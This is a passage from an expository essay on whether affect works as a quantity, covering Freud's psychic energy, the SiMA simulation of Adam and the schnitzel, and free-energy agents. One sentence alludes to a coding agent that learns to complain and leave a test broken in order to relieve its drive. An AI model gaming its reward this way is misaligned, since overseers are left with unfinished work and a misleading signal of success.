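| Quota of affect | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arousal | Yes | No, it fades | No | Sometimes | Often |
| Spreading activation | Yes | No, it decays | Not usually | No | Yes |
| Limited capacity | Yes | No | Yes, at a given moment | No | Indirectly |
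| Error signal | Yes | Until the goal is met | No | Yes | Usually |

Each of these models leaves something out, and most leave out displacement. Arousal, activation and capacity also lack valence. Concentrating hard, for example, is not in itself pleasant or unpleasant. Freud gave his quantity valence by treating its increase as unpleasant, and an error signal can have valence in the same way if the goal matters to the system.

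### Does psychic energy explain anything?

Freud conceded from the start that nobody could measure the amount of affect. He compared it to the electric fluid in physicists' calculations, and said the idea was justified for the time being because it connected and explained many different conditions. However, physicists could measure electric charge long before they knew what carried it, which weakens the comparison.

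Freud did suggest an indirect measure. When a patient tries to think about a repressed idea, he meets resistance, and Freud took its strength as a measure of the compulsion that had replaced the idea. But the same doctor judged both strengths and already expected them to agree. Kahneman had a better method for mental effort. Pupils widen as a task gets harder, so a researcher can estimate effort without asking how hard the person is trying. Measurement is easier still in an artificial agent because an experimenter can read every internal number, but she would still have to show that a particular number does what affect is supposed to do.

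The charge of circularity seems more serious. If we say that a patient has a powerful phobia because a large amount of affect is attached to the idea, and our only evidence for the large amount is the powerful phobia, we have only redescribed the phobia. *Understanding Metapsychology with the Computer Paradigm* (Hartmann Cardelle and Dietrich, 2022) reviews this dispute and quotes the psychologist Robert Holt, who complained that when Freud stopped writing about nerve cells and began to write about a mental apparatus, he kept his old biological assumptions in a form that advances in brain science could no longer correct. Pribram and Gill similarly thought that the theory had become an untestable metaphor.

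Conservation offers a partial way to avoid this circularity. If displacement moves a fixed amount of affect, the original idea must weaken as the substitute strengthens, and reconnecting the two should remove the symptom. Freud claimed to have seen symptoms disappear this way, and wrote that a hysterical compulsion clears up at once when its origin comes to light. But his cases are poor evidence for this. He told the mother who feared knives what her hidden thoughts were, and she then tearfully confessed that her marriage was unhappy. His diagnosis may have been correct, but a distressed patient may also agree with her doctor's suggestion and feel better because she talked to him.

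Freud's own observations also count against the idea that the amount of energy explains everything. He found that some of the most distressing memories, such as remorse over bad actions, were not repressed. If great displeasure were enough to cause repression, these memories should have been among the first repressed. He therefore added a second condition unrelated to quantity, that the idea must be sexual. As Palacio Espasa explains, Freud had also treated anxiety as transformed sexual energy, but in 1926 he redefined it as a signal by which the ego warns of danger. Such a signal depends on what the ego expects to happen and doesn't require a conserved quantity of energy.

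Hartmann Cardelle and Dietrich reply that the theory can be tested if one treats the nervous system as a biological computer. The mental apparatus then describes how that computer processes information, and researchers can test the description by writing it as a program. They go too far in calling Freud's the only psychological theory that allows this, since people have also programmed spreading activation and many other models. But a theorist who writes such a program must specify exactly how much affect moves, when, and where. Several groups have tried to write one.

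The last objection comes from biology. Sasso and Cottam point out that Freud imagined a nerve cell as a passive reservoir that fills with energy from outside, whereas biologists now regard it as an active device that uses its own metabolic energy to modify the signals it passes on. A cell excites another by prompting it to spend its own energy rather than by transferring its charge, so the first need not lose what the second gains. This removes the physical basis for the third requirement, at least as Freud first imagined it.

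Defenders sometimes answer that the *Project* was ahead of its time, and Hartmann Cardelle and Dietrich cite research suggesting that much of what Freud wrote about nerve cells was correct. This defence is fair for his theory of memory, in which experience makes lasting changes at the junctions between cells, but it doesn't support his idea of a quantity that flows across them. Freud himself had doubts within weeks of finishing the draft. In November 1895 he wrote that he no longer understood the state of mind in which he had produced it, and in 1915 he said that every attempt to trace ideas to nerve cells had failed.

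Historians offer a different defence, that Freud's energy was a serious attempt to apply the science of his day, though that doesn't make his theory true. *Free Energy in Psychoanalysis and Neuroscience* (Solms, Fonagy and colleagues, 2020) includes two articles on this history by Tran The, Magistretti and Ansermet, the second with another colleague. One covers the foundations of Freud's energy model, and the other covers the influence on him of the second law of thermodynamics, by which an isolated system runs down towards equilibrium. This background makes his search for a state of minimum tension much easier to understand, but it also shows how loosely he borrowed from physics. *Principle of (Neuronal) Inertia* notes that he started from the physical law of motion but then focused on an active tendency of the nervous system. Freud's nerve cells tend to rid themselves of their quantity,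 whereas a moving ball has no tendency to rid itself of its motion.

A stronger reply is that a quantity can belong to a whole system without belonging to any of its parts. In the same collection, Connolly and van Deventer argue that mental life has its own principles, which biological processes produce but don't fully explain. They give the example of chickens, whose pecking produces a ranking that then determines which bird pecks which, though no single chicken contains the ranking. Affect might likewise be a property of large networks of cells, and could in principle rise, persist and shift from one idea to another without any cell passing energy to the next. Connolly and van Deventer admit that nobody has adequately connected Freud's pleasure principle to the workings of the nervous system. They hope to do so with variational free energy, a statistical quantity that has little in common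 with Freud's energy except the name.

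## Artificial agents built with quantities of affect

Programs that represent affect as a quantity have existed since the 1960s. To write one, a programmer has to decide how much affect moves from one idea to another, where it goes and what uses it up, whereas a theorist can leave the amount unspecified. These programs therefore make it easier to see which parts of the energy theory explain anything.

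### Two early programs

In the early 1960s the American psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wrote a program that simulated a neurotic process. It held a set of beliefs, each with a number called its charge. If a strongly charged belief conflicted with another, the program altered the charged belief before expressing it. For example, hatred of one's father might conflict with the belief that one ought to love him. The program could then replace the father with someone else, or make the father the one who hates. Expressing a belief lowered its charge.

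In Colby's program, a belief's charge was separate from its content, and expression discharged it, much as Freud had proposed. But the program had no body and could only produce sentences. It showed that a theory of defence could be definite enough to run on a computer, but it couldn't show that people's minds work that way.

Juan Velásquez, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published an architecture called Cathexis in 1997. The name is the English translators' word for attaching affect to an idea. Each basic emotion, such as fear or anger, had its own intensity, which the program updated roughly as follows:

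new intensity = old intensity after some decay + what events add + what other emotions add − what other emotions suppress.

The intensities then influenced which behaviour took control of the agent. In 1998 Velásquez added emotional memories modelled on Damasio's somatic markers. If a robot had learned to associate an object with an emotion, encountering the object again triggered that emotion, which biased the robot's next action.

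Despite its name, Cathexis has emotional intensities that behave little like Freud's quantity of affect. They fade even if the agent does nothing, and when fear suppresses joy, fear doesn't gain the intensity that joy loses. The emotional memories are closer to Damasio's somatic markers, because a learned cue brings back a whole emotional state that can affect several behaviours. But they don't need a map of the robot's own condition, so they would not pass the earlier test for a functional somatic marker.

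### From an empty stomach to a choice

Engineers and psychoanalysts at the Vienna University of Technology built SiMA (Simulation of the Mental Apparatus and Applications), the most thorough attempt to program Freud's theory. Dietmar Dietrich, who later wrote the defence of Freud's theory with Hartmann Cardelle, started the project in 1999, and it was called ARS until 2015. *Natural Scientific, Psychoanalytical Model of the Psyche for Simulation and Emulation* (Brandstätter, Dietrich and colleagues, 2015) describes its two main characters, Adam and Bodo, who live in a simulated world that contains a Wiener schnitzel.

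The designers avoid the word "energy" because it already has a meaning in physics. They use "psychic intensity" instead, which they define as a way of valuing things. An older version of the model, still listed on the SiMA website, had a store labelled "psychic energy".

The signal begins in Adam's simulated body, where sensors report such things as blood sugar, stomach contents and stamina. A shortage creates tension in a drive. According to the SIMA wiki's *Drives*, the program keeps a buffer for each drive that works like a tank:

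new level = old level + inflow − relief.

The level sets the strength of the drive, and the program counts the amount of relief as pleasure. This is similar to homeostatic reward, which also comes from reducing a drive.

Adam has four drives for self-preservation (stomach, stamina, rectum and fluid balance) and four sexual drives (oral, anal, genital and phallic). Each drive then gets a quota of affect, a number between 0 and 1. The program splits each quota into an aggressive part, which aims to take an object apart, and a libidinous part, which aims to unite with the object or absorb it, making sixteen numbers in all. The ratio between the two parts is one of Adam's personality settings.

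Next, the program searches Adam's memory for objects and actions that have satisfied each drive before, and gives more value to those that brought more pleasure. Brandstätter and colleagues describe this step in words, but a simple formula fits it. If q is the quota of a drive and m is how well an object has satisfied that drive in the past, the object's value is

value = q₁m₁ + q₂m₂ + …

Suppose Adam can choose between an apple and a carrot, and has learned that carrots are more filling and apples are juicier.

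| | Satisfies hunger | Satisfies thirst | Value when hunger is 0.6 and thirst is 0.2 | Value when both are 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Carrot | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

Adam takes the carrot in the first case and the apple in the second, though his memories are the same. If he were hungry but not thirsty, he would choose the carrot however hungry he was, because a larger quota would raise both values in the same proportion. The amount of affect can change the choice only when something competes with it, such as another drive or a rule.

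### Where the quantity moves

The program now moves a share of every drive's quota into a common store. The designers call this share neutralized psychic intensity, after the psychoanalytic idea that the ego borrows its strength from the drives. For Adam, this share is 80% of his sexual quotas and 50% of his self-preservation quotas. If his hunger and thirst are 0.6 each and his sexual drives add up to 0.5, the store receives 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.0. The drives keep 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, so the total stays at 1.7.

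This is a transfer in Freud's sense because the store gains exactly what the drives lose. Brandstätter and colleagues state as a general rule that the sum of all valuations stays the same, so a reduction in one place requires an increase in another.

Adam's self-control draws on the store, which determines how far ahead he plans, how well he directs his attention and how strongly his internal rules act on him. The SIMA wiki's *F56* explains how the program shares it out. The program divides the store before the parts that need intensity can signal how much they need, so it estimates their needs from their demands over the previous five cycles. The parts later report how much they used, and the program converts some of that amount into pleasure. Thinking is therefore mildly enjoyable for Adam in the functional sense, which gives him a second source of pleasure besides relief.

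At about the same stage, the program calculates Adam's emotion from four numbers: pleasure, unpleasure, and the totals of the aggressive and libidinous quotas. Memories that the present scene calls up also contribute.

| What dominates | Neither part stands out | High libidinous part | High aggressive part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Happiness | Satiation | Elation |
| Unpleasure | Fear | Sadness | Anger |

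A conflict with one of Adam's rules then triggers a defence. In reversal of affect, the program turns aggression into anxiety, or anger into guilt. In sublimation, it changes the goal to a more acceptable one, from eating the schnitzel alone to sharing it. Adam is likely to reverse the affect when he has little neutralized intensity and to sublimate when he has a lot.

Whatever gets past the defences becomes a possible goal. The program checks which goals are realistic, generates possible plans for reaching them, and picks the plan with the most expected pleasure and the least expected unpleasure. The strongest emotions also reach this stage and bias the choice towards plans that Adam followed when he was last in a similar state. Brandstätter and colleagues call these later signals "feelings", and Dietrich writes in the preface that machines will one day have feelings of their own kind. Adam's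 "feelings" are sets of numbers in the program, and nothing in the design shows that he experiences them.

### What the simulations tested

The team's psychoanalysts wrote the test cases, to keep the engineers from bringing in the usual ideas of artificial intelligence. In the first, Adam is hungry, finds a schnitzel and then notices Bodo, who reminds him of his older brother. He can share the schnitzel, eat it, give it away, attack Bodo or do nothing. This case was meant to show that the parts of the model could work together.

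In the second case Bodo acts too, and changes in Adam's settings should change what he does.

| Adam's settings | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|
| Little neutralized intensity and strongly aggressive drives | Eats the schnitzel alone |
| Mainly libidinous drives and very frightening memories of his brother | Leaves |
| More neutralized intensity | Shares the schnitzel or gives it to Bodo |

These were predictions, because the team was still programming the second case in 2015. If Adam behaved differently, they would look for a mistake in the program or the theory. That is fair, but they also wrote that "it can be assumed that the experiments will verify" the model. They had chosen Adam's memories, his personality and the rules that connect them to his behaviour, so success would mostly show that the program worked as intended.

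In *Simulation of Foundational Human Information-Processing in Social Context*, a doctoral thesis from the project, Schaat (2016) reports that a version of the model matched detailed predictions made in advance. Changing an agent's personality, surroundings or internal state made it cooperative, aggressive or evasive. Schaat also simulated environmentally friendly choices on social media and set out to replicate an empirical experiment. Trying to replicate an experiment is a better kind of test, because real data can contradict a model in a way that its designers' expectations can't. But a model with this many settings can match people's choices even if its quotas don't correspond to anything in their minds.

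An earlier thesis by Charlotte Rösener, which Brandstätter and colleagues summarise, has the clearest comparison. In 2007 Rösener simulated two groups of robots competing for limited energy. The groups had identical bodies but different mental abilities, and the robots with greater mental abilities were noticeably more likely to survive. Rösener's model covered perception, knowledge, memory and inner conflict, so the result compares whole designs and can't show that the affect made the difference. Gonçalves's experiment with "emotional" creatures has the same weakness.

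Zucker and Dietrich suggest that SiMA's simulated case studies provide a way to validate theories of neuropsychoanalysis, the field that tries to connect Freud's ideas with brain science. "Validate" seems too strong. A working program shows that someone can state the theory without obvious contradictions, which matters because critics had called it an untestable metaphor. To show that the theory is true of people, the team would need to find behaviour that it predicts and simpler theories don't.

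### The five requirements

The three systems differ most over transfer.

| Requirement | Colby's program | Cathexis | SiMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude apart from content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Persists until discharged | Largely | No, it fades | Yes, in the drive tanks |
| Loss here, gain there | Unclear | No | Sometimes |
| Action or expression reduces it | Yes, expression | Not necessarily | Yes |
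| Effect on choice grows with amount | Yes | Yes | Yes, if something competes |

SiMA transfers intensity in some cases but apparently not in others. Neutralization moves intensity from the drives to the store. Sublimation moves some from the schnitzel to Bodo, as the person to share the schnitzel with. But the most Freudian event in the story, in which Adam's old rivalry with his brother affects how he treats Bodo, doesn't seem to be a transfer. Seeing Bodo activates memories of the brother, which produce additional aggression. Brandstätter and colleagues do not describe the memories as losing anything. If they keep their full charge, Adam's hostility has only spread by association. New aggression from a memory also seems hard to reconcile with the rule that the total stays the same.

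The designers had to decide what counts as satisfying a drive and so discharges it. Eating raises Adam's blood sugar, so his sensors can register the relief. Sharing has no effect on his body, so the program lets him see himself share, looks up how much that action has satisfied a drive before, and lowers the drive by that amount. Adam can't recognise longer actions from a single glimpse, so for those the program lowers the drive when the plan ends, using a stored value for "psychic satisfaction".

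Giving an action its own satisfaction value makes sense for sharing, which may really satisfy a social need. But if a designer sets the value too high, the agent can relieve its drive without meeting the need behind it, like the coding agent that learns to complain and leave the test broken. Hunger is less prone to this problem because an empty stomach soon raises the drive again.

### More than a priority weight?

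An ordinary program can rank its options as in the apple and carrot example, by multiplying how much each need matters by how well each option meets it. If the quotas did nothing else, calling them affect would add nothing, because renaming them "weights" wouldn't change any of the program's choices.

The designers partly agree. Brandstätter and colleagues write that valuation ultimately serves to prioritize actions, and they reject the idea that it behaves like physical energy. They defend valuation mainly by arguing that people could not decide without it. They note that the chess champion Garry Kasparov looked only a few moves ahead and relied on experience, while the computer Deep Blue calculated millions of combinations. Values learned from experience reduce the number of plans an agent has to consider, and Damasio thinks somatic markers do the same.

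A sceptic can answer that chess programs also use scores to abandon bad lines early, and that nobody needs psychoanalysis to explain those scores. Dietrich complains in the preface that computer engineers dismiss psychoanalytic findings because they can't be proved immediately. But an engineer could accept all of those findings and still ask why the program needs anything more than weights.

The better answer is neutralized intensity, which the designers mention but do not use in this argument. A priority weight represents how much one thing matters compared with another. Neutralized intensity also affects how long Adam thinks, whether his rules restrain him and which defence he uses. Suppose the carrot belongs to Bodo, who will fight for it. An Adam with little neutralized intensity may grab it, while one with more may foresee the fight and take the apple. The weights on food are the same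 in both cases. The choice differs because one internal quantity has changed several processes together, which is one of the conditions for a functional analogue of emotion.

A programmer could still copy this with ordinary weights and a separate setting for how long to think. In SiMA, however, the two are connected because the drives fill the store, and this predicts a difference in behavior that can be tested. If Adam's hunger is 0.6 and his other drives are at zero, the store gets 0.3. If his thirst is also raised to 0.6, the store gets 0.6, and he should plan further ahead even about things unrelated to drinking. An agent with ordinary weights and a fixed limit on planning would not. If the two agents did equally well in the same world, then even if the connection were faithful to Freud, it would be an unnecessary complication.

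The same calculation implies that, with a fixed percentage, Adam has more available for thinking when he is needier. Freud believed the opposite, and most people's experience of being very hungry probably supports him. Brandstätter and colleagues let Adam's internal state change the percentages, so a lower rate at high tension could fix this problem. However, in the second schnitzel case they set the amount of neutralized intensity in advance, so the case can show how a given amount affects Adam's behaviour, but not whether his drives would supply the right amount at the right time.

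None of the comparisons described here isolates this mechanism. The most useful experiment would keep Adam's memories, rules and planning the same and remove only the link between his drives and the store. Until then, SiMA is best regarded as a detailed demonstration that affect can work as a shared quantity in an agent. There is little evidence that it works better than separate numbers would.

### Drives around a language model

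SiMA's designers had to program Adam's knowledge by hand, and it covers little besides schnitzels and siblings. A language model has much broader knowledge, so in 2026 drives have returned in designs where a language model is one part of a larger program. The rest of the program stores the internal state, and the language model generates the text.

In such a design, a suspicious message might raise an alert level. The program would then restrict which files the language model can use, make its replies more guarded and keep the alert level high for the next few messages. Unlike a filter on the model's output, this state would persist and affect several processes. Different parts of the program can also push toward conflicting actions, such as answering quickly and withholding information, and the outcome depends on how strong each push is at that moment.

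There is still much less evidence for this approach than for SiMA. Its proponents have tested individual components on invented conversations, which can show only that the components run. Showing that the drives change the model's decisions, let alone improve them, would require a comparison with the same language model without the drives.

In Mohamadi and Yavari's simulation, language models can give each other power. These transfers are real, but power is a resource that the agents exchange, not an amount of affect attached to their ideas.

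How the drive reaches the language model probably matters a great deal. The simplest method is to write the state into the model's instructions, for instance by telling it that its fear is 0.8. The model may then become cautious mainly because it has learned from stories how frightened people behave, with the number having little effect. An experimenter could check by changing 0.8 to 0.3 while keeping the word "fear", and then by keeping the number but calling it "variable A". If the word affects the model's behavior and the number doesn't, the model is imitating a frightened person.

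A program can avoid this problem by using the drive to control how many options the model generates, which memories it retrieves or how long it works before it answers, without ever mentioning the drive to the model. The effect on choice would then depend on the quantity rather than on what the model has read about fear. A fair test would compare three versions of the same agent: one with the drive, one with fixed settings equal to the drive's average effect, and one whose settings vary as much but at random times. The first version would have to outperform both others to show that the timing of changes in the agent's state helps.

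## Free energy and uncertainty as affect

Connolly and van Deventer took variational free energy from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who argues that living things survive by keeping what they sense close to what they are built to expect. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (2019), Solms, a psychoanalyst and neuropsychologist, applies this to feeling, in a theory he developed with Friston. He proposes that a creature feels displeasure as it becomes less certain of meeting a need, and pleasure as it becomes more certain. This theory does not require anything to flow from one idea to another.

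*An economic model of the drives from Friston's free energy perspective* explains that in the physics of Freud's day, Hermann von Helmholtz used "free energy" to mean energy that is available to do work. Freud needed something that demands work, as hunger demands that a baby do something about it. Friston's free energy, a statistical quantity that a system has to keep low, suits Freud's purpose better.

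### A measure of surprise

Suppose a delivery robot has a warning light for its battery. According to the robot's model, the battery is equally likely to be low or full. The light comes on 80% of the time when the battery is low and 20% of the time when it is full. The light is now on.

Write o for this observation and s for the true state of the battery. The robot's model gives each combination a probability, p(o, s), and q(s) is the robot's current belief about the battery. Variational free energy is

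F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)],

where E_q means the average over the states, weighted by the robot's belief.

| Battery | Belief before updating | p(o, s) | Belief after updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Full | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.2 |

Before the robot takes the light into account, its free energy is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.916.

Once it has updated its belief, the figure is

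0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693.

No other belief would give a lower free energy. If the robot became certain that the battery was low, its free energy would go back up to 0.916. The remaining 0.693 is −ln 0.5, which measures how surprising the light was under a model that gave it a 50% chance. To reduce surprise further, the robot has to improve its model or act to get less surprising observations.

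Free energy here is measured in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits, not in joules. The figures would be the same on an efficient chip or a wasteful one, and they don't measure the robot's battery charge. Free energy is also not conserved. When the robot changed its belief, free energy fell by 0.223 nats without rising anywhere else, whereas in Freud's account displaced affect had to reappear in another idea.

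The example also shows that falling free energy can't simply be pleasure. The robot's free energy fell as it became more confident that its battery was low, even though a low battery is bad for it. Friston deals with this by treating needs as expectations. If the robot's model gives a full battery a probability of 0.9, the warning light produces 1.35 nats of surprise and its absence only 0.30, so a low battery counts as a bad result. But the same probability then has to represent both what the robot expects and what it wants, and these often differ. A person with chronic pain, for example, expects to hurt tomorrow but doesn't want to. Many newer models therefore store preferences separately from beliefs.

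### Plans, precision and valence

Variational free energy scores a belief about something the agent has already observed. To choose what to do, an agent has to score observations it hasn't made yet, and expected free energy does this for each plan. Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, write it as

G(π) = risk + ambiguity,

where π is the plan. Risk measures how far the predicted observations differ from the preferred ones. If the robot prefers to end up charged 90% of the time, a plan that achieves this has a risk of 0, and one that succeeds half the time has a risk of 0.51 nats. Ambiguity measures how little the observations would tell the agent about the true state. A gauge that is right 80% of the time adds 0.50 nats, and a perfect gauge adds nothing. An agent that wants a low total therefore has a reason to go and find things out.

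It is less clear that an agent needs this second quantity, expected free energy. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) claims that standard statistical methods can solve the same problem without it. If this is right, using expected free energy is a design choice rather than a consequence of the need to stay alive.

Precision is the confidence an agent places in a signal or a plan. Sensory precision determines how much a reading changes the agent's beliefs. Policy precision, γ, determines how strongly the agent favors the plan with the best score. The probability of each plan is proportional to exp(−γG), where G is the plan's score and lower scores are better.

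| Policy precision | Chance of choosing the better plan |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 4 | 98% |

Joffily and Coricelli (2013) proposed that valence is the rate at which free energy falls, so an agent is in a good state while its free energy is falling. Hesp and colleagues (2021) instead derived valence from changes in policy precision, so an agent is in a good state while evidence accumulates that its plans are working. For example, a robot with a draining battery becomes more confident if it finds the corridor to its charger clear, and less confident if it finds the corridor blocked.

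A robot that has lost confidence therefore spreads its choices over more plans, including some it would normally ignore. The loss of confidence affects every plan the robot is considering, much as a mood does.

However, the proposal has trouble with states that don't change, as does Freud's account of pleasure as a fall in tension. Someone serving a long prison sentence may know exactly how each day will go and still be miserable. A defender could say that the prisoner's prospects are far from what he prefers, but that distance may stay the same, and the proposal concerns changes.

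### Conflict and defence

Freud thought of inner conflict as a contest between amounts of psychic energy. In *Expected Free Energy Formalizes Conflict Underlying Defense in Freudian Psychoanalysis*, Connolly (2018) agrees that conflict needs quantities of some kind but thinks psychic energy failed to provide them. He proposes that a person is in conflict when opposing plans have similar expected free energy.

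One of his examples is a young child whose mother leaves the room and returns. The child is both angry with her and afraid, and no single action would satisfy both emotions. If two plans each have a score of 2, the child is equally likely to follow either, and raising the policy precision doesn't help because neither plan is better.

Defence then means changing how confident the child is in certain beliefs about outcomes. If she becomes surer that anger will drive her mother away, the angry plan's score might rise to 3. With a precision of 1, she would then choose the other plan 73% of the time. Connolly argues that such a change can become entrenched, because it limits how the person develops afterwards. That seems plausible, since a child who never shows anger can't find out whether it would drive her mother away.

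This improves on Freud in one respect, because the opposing sides can now be measured in the same unit. But the definition is so broad that it applies equally well to someone who can't decide between two restaurants, even though Connolly complains that other researchers study conflicts that are mostly conscious and have no obvious connection with repression.

### Why uncertainty might be felt

Solms thinks only some self-regulating systems have feelings. He says thermostats are not conscious, and people regulate their blood pressure without feeling it. In his view, feeling becomes useful when reflexes and habits no longer fit the situation and a creature has to choose. The creature can then feel which need matters most and whether things are getting better or worse, in time to try something else.

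Solms's main biological evidence comes from children born with almost no cerebral cortex. They smile, laugh, cry, and prefer some people and toys to others. By contrast, a small injury in the upper brainstem can put a person into a coma. Solms concludes that the brainstem generates affect and that affect is the most basic form of consciousness. The children's behaviour is good evidence that some emotional responses don't need the cortex, but it doesn't show that the brainstem tracks uncertainty.

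Solms also argues that it makes no sense to ask why feeling comes with experience, because nobody has a feeling they can't feel. One can ask this about seeing, because people can see and remember things unconsciously. He is right about the ordinary meaning of "feeling", but if a feeling is conscious by definition, we can't call a machine's internal state a feeling until we know that it is conscious.

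He accepts that something unconscious could conceivably do the same job, but replies that animals could also conceivably get around without legs, and many still use them. The comparison is reasonable for animals, but it weakens his case for machines, because cars get around without legs and a program might likewise do the job of feeling without any feeling.

An experimenter can test whether an agent's uncertainty about its needs biases its choices by changing the uncertainty and observing what the agent chooses. This kind of experiment cannot settle whether the agent feels the uncertainty, so that claim needs separate evidence.

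### An agent with three needs

In 2021 the philosopher Luca Possati proposed that designers of general AI should start from the emotional systems deep in the brain, as Solms and the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp describe them, instead of the cognitive abilities of the cortex. Solms's group has been building a much smaller system along these lines. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with a simulated body that has to meet three separate needs in a changing environment.

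The agent can't read the true state of its body. At each step, the simulator gives it a limited set of signals from the body and the surroundings, and the agent sends back an action. Its beliefs about its needs are therefore estimates and can be wrong. The group calls the boundary between the agent and the simulator a Markov blanket, meaning that the two affect each other only through these signals and actions.

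The agent then decides which need to act on by comparing its needs with one another and with the opportunities it expects. Similarly, a person may notice a full bladder only when a long lecture ends. The agent works flexibly on the chosen need, adjusting its confidence in its plan as results come in. Meanwhile, it handles the other needs with routine responses at fixed levels of confidence. It then reconsiders which need should come first.

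This design is closer to a functional somatic marker than an ordinary value estimate is. The agent has a map of its own condition, which can differ from its actual condition, and when it considers a plan, it predicts how that condition would change. Unlike in Damasio's account, the agent works out this prediction while planning and doesn't need a learned emotional response to recall it.

Solms and colleagues argue that an agent like this can't treat its needs as interchangeable. Suppose an animal in a burning building has a need to cool down of 8/10 and a need for breathable air of 8/10. If it simply added these together, its total need would be 16/20, and it could halve that by getting away from the flames and ignoring its need for air, but it would then suffocate.

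The example is a good objection to adding needs together, and to the idea of a common energy that can pass freely between them. An animal whose distress about air turned into thirst would still be short of air. But the example doesn't rule out a common measure for comparing plans. For instance, an animal's chance of surviving the next ten minutes is a single number, and without air it is close to zero, however cool the animal is. Solms and colleagues acknowledge that their agent ultimately compares plans by one number, expected free energy, which it calculates from a model that keeps the needs separate.

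They also suggest that the difference in kind between needs may be the evolutionary basis of qualia, the felt qualities of experience. They give height and weight as an example of things that differ in kind. But a spreadsheet also keeps height and weight in separate columns, and nobody thinks it feels them, so separate categories are not enough to produce distinct feelings, though they may be necessary.

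### What foraging agents have done

Solms and colleagues report no experimental results for the agent, but they cite an early version of its architecture. *Sophisticated Learning* (Hodson, Bassett and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) describes simulated agents that needed food, water and sleep on a grid of 100 squares. The resources moved with the seasons. An agent could find out the season by visiting a hill, but it had to learn where the resources were in each season. It died if any one of these needs went unmet for too long.

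The new agent planned ahead for what it would learn as well as what it would find. In the 40th trial, it survived an average of 40.8 steps, about 8% more than a similar agent that didn't plan its learning (37.7 steps) and about 35% more than one based on a standard reinforcement learning method (30.3 steps).

Reducing uncertainty also had a drawback, and it helped only when the agents had something useful to learn. In the first few trials, the reinforcement learners did slightly better than the other agents, probably because the others spent more time visiting the hill. When Hodson and colleagues told the agents how the environment worked, reinforcement learning also beat the older of the two free-energy methods, most likely for the same reason.

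However, these agents had exact readings of their hunger, thirst and tiredness. Their uncertainty was only about the world, so the experiment doesn't test whether uncertainty about a need works like affect.

*Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, more relevant experiment, in which an agent received noisy signals about hunger, thirst and suffocation. One version of the agent received the correct level for each need 65% of the time. Another version sharpened the signal to 90% for whichever need it believed was most urgent, and the other signals dropped to about 57% so that the total stayed the same.

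Over 11 layouts, the agent that sharpened its most urgent signal survived to the end of 41% of trials, compared with 20% for the agent with equal signals. A third version sharpened the signal for its least urgent need and did worse than both, so unequal attention helped only when it went to the right need. When the researchers let the sharper signal affect the agent's beliefs but not its planning, about half the benefit disappeared. The agent also learned what its sharpened signals meant about twice as fast. One internal estimate changed perception, planning and learning together, as one would expect of a functional analogue of emotion.

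In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, Grimbly and colleagues compared this mechanism with a simpler one, in which thirst makes the agent value water more. Hunger, thirst and lack of oxygen could now all kill the agent, and drinking used up oxygen. The table shows how much of a 120-step episode the agents survived on the original 11 layouts.

| How the agent responded to an urgent need | Average survival |
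|---|---|
| Neither mechanism | 56% |
| Stronger preference for food or water | 67% |
| Sharper signal about the need | 83% |
| Both | 94% |

The improvement from stronger preferences alone was too uncertain to rely on. Stronger preferences seemed to help most on layouts where the basic agent struggled, so the researchers tested this on 72 new layouts. They made almost no difference on the 24 hardest layouts and helped most on the easiest. Averaged over all 72, each mechanism improved survival, and the two together improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects.

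Survival time alone couldn't show whether sharper signals or stronger preferences had helped an agent live longer, so the researchers also measured what was happening inside it. Sharper signals mainly made the agent more certain of its condition, while stronger preferences kept its most endangered need further from the lethal limit.

Sharpening a bodily signal in these simulations made it more accurate, so the agent may have done better simply because it had better information. The researchers partly addressed this with a version in which the signals stayed equally noisy and the agent only treated the urgent one as more reliable. That agent still survived longer than the basic agent on the six layouts they tried.

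These experiments are good evidence that a need-driven change in precision can bias choices and improve them. They don't test the proposal about valence, because policy precision, the agent's confidence in its plans, stayed fixed in both. To test that proposal, one would let this confidence rise and fall with the agent's success, then make the same kinds of comparison used to test a drive around a language model.

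### The place preference test

At a conference in Kathmandu in 2024, researchers on animal and artificial consciousness took an informal vote on which single test gives the best evidence that a non-human agent is conscious. They chose hedonic place preference. An animal that returns to a place where it found food may just be following an inherited tendency. But zebrafish also return to a place where they received a drug such as cocaine, which meets no need that evolution prepared them for. A natural interpretation is that they go back because they liked the feeling.

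Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would behave in the same way, but they report no test of this. The experimenter would present signals that used to accompany relief from a need, without providing the relief. The agent would infer that it could satisfy the need there, prioritize it, and keep coming back. Eventually the unmet need would grow so severe that the agent's other signals outweighed the false one, and it would stop returning.

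An obvious objection is that the experimenter has merely hijacked the agent's reward signal. Solms and colleagues reply that human addiction can be described the same way. Their reply is fair, because a person whose reward system has been tricked can still feel pleasure, but it shows only that hijacking is compatible with feeling.

They admit that passing the test would settle nothing. A program with a faulty sensor that registered cocaine as food would also keep returning to the cocaine, and they would not credit it with feelings. They treat the mechanism as decisive, above all the gap between the agent's uncertain estimate of its needs and the real state of its body. They had hoped to agree on a test with their peers in advance so that critics couldn't change the criteria. Relying on the mechanism brings them back to the question that the critics dispute.

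The gap is also easy to create. Suppose the server program described earlier gets noisy readings of its memory, temperature and disk space, and attends to whichever seems most urgent. It then has several kinds of need and imperfect information about them. Some people would accept that it has very simple feelings, but most would probably take the example as a reason to doubt that the mechanism is enough for feeling.

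The test could still help assess the claim about choice. If the agent kept returning to the false signal, researchers could hold its estimate of the need at the true value to find out whether a mistaken belief about its own condition was causing the behaviour.

### Too broad, or not alive

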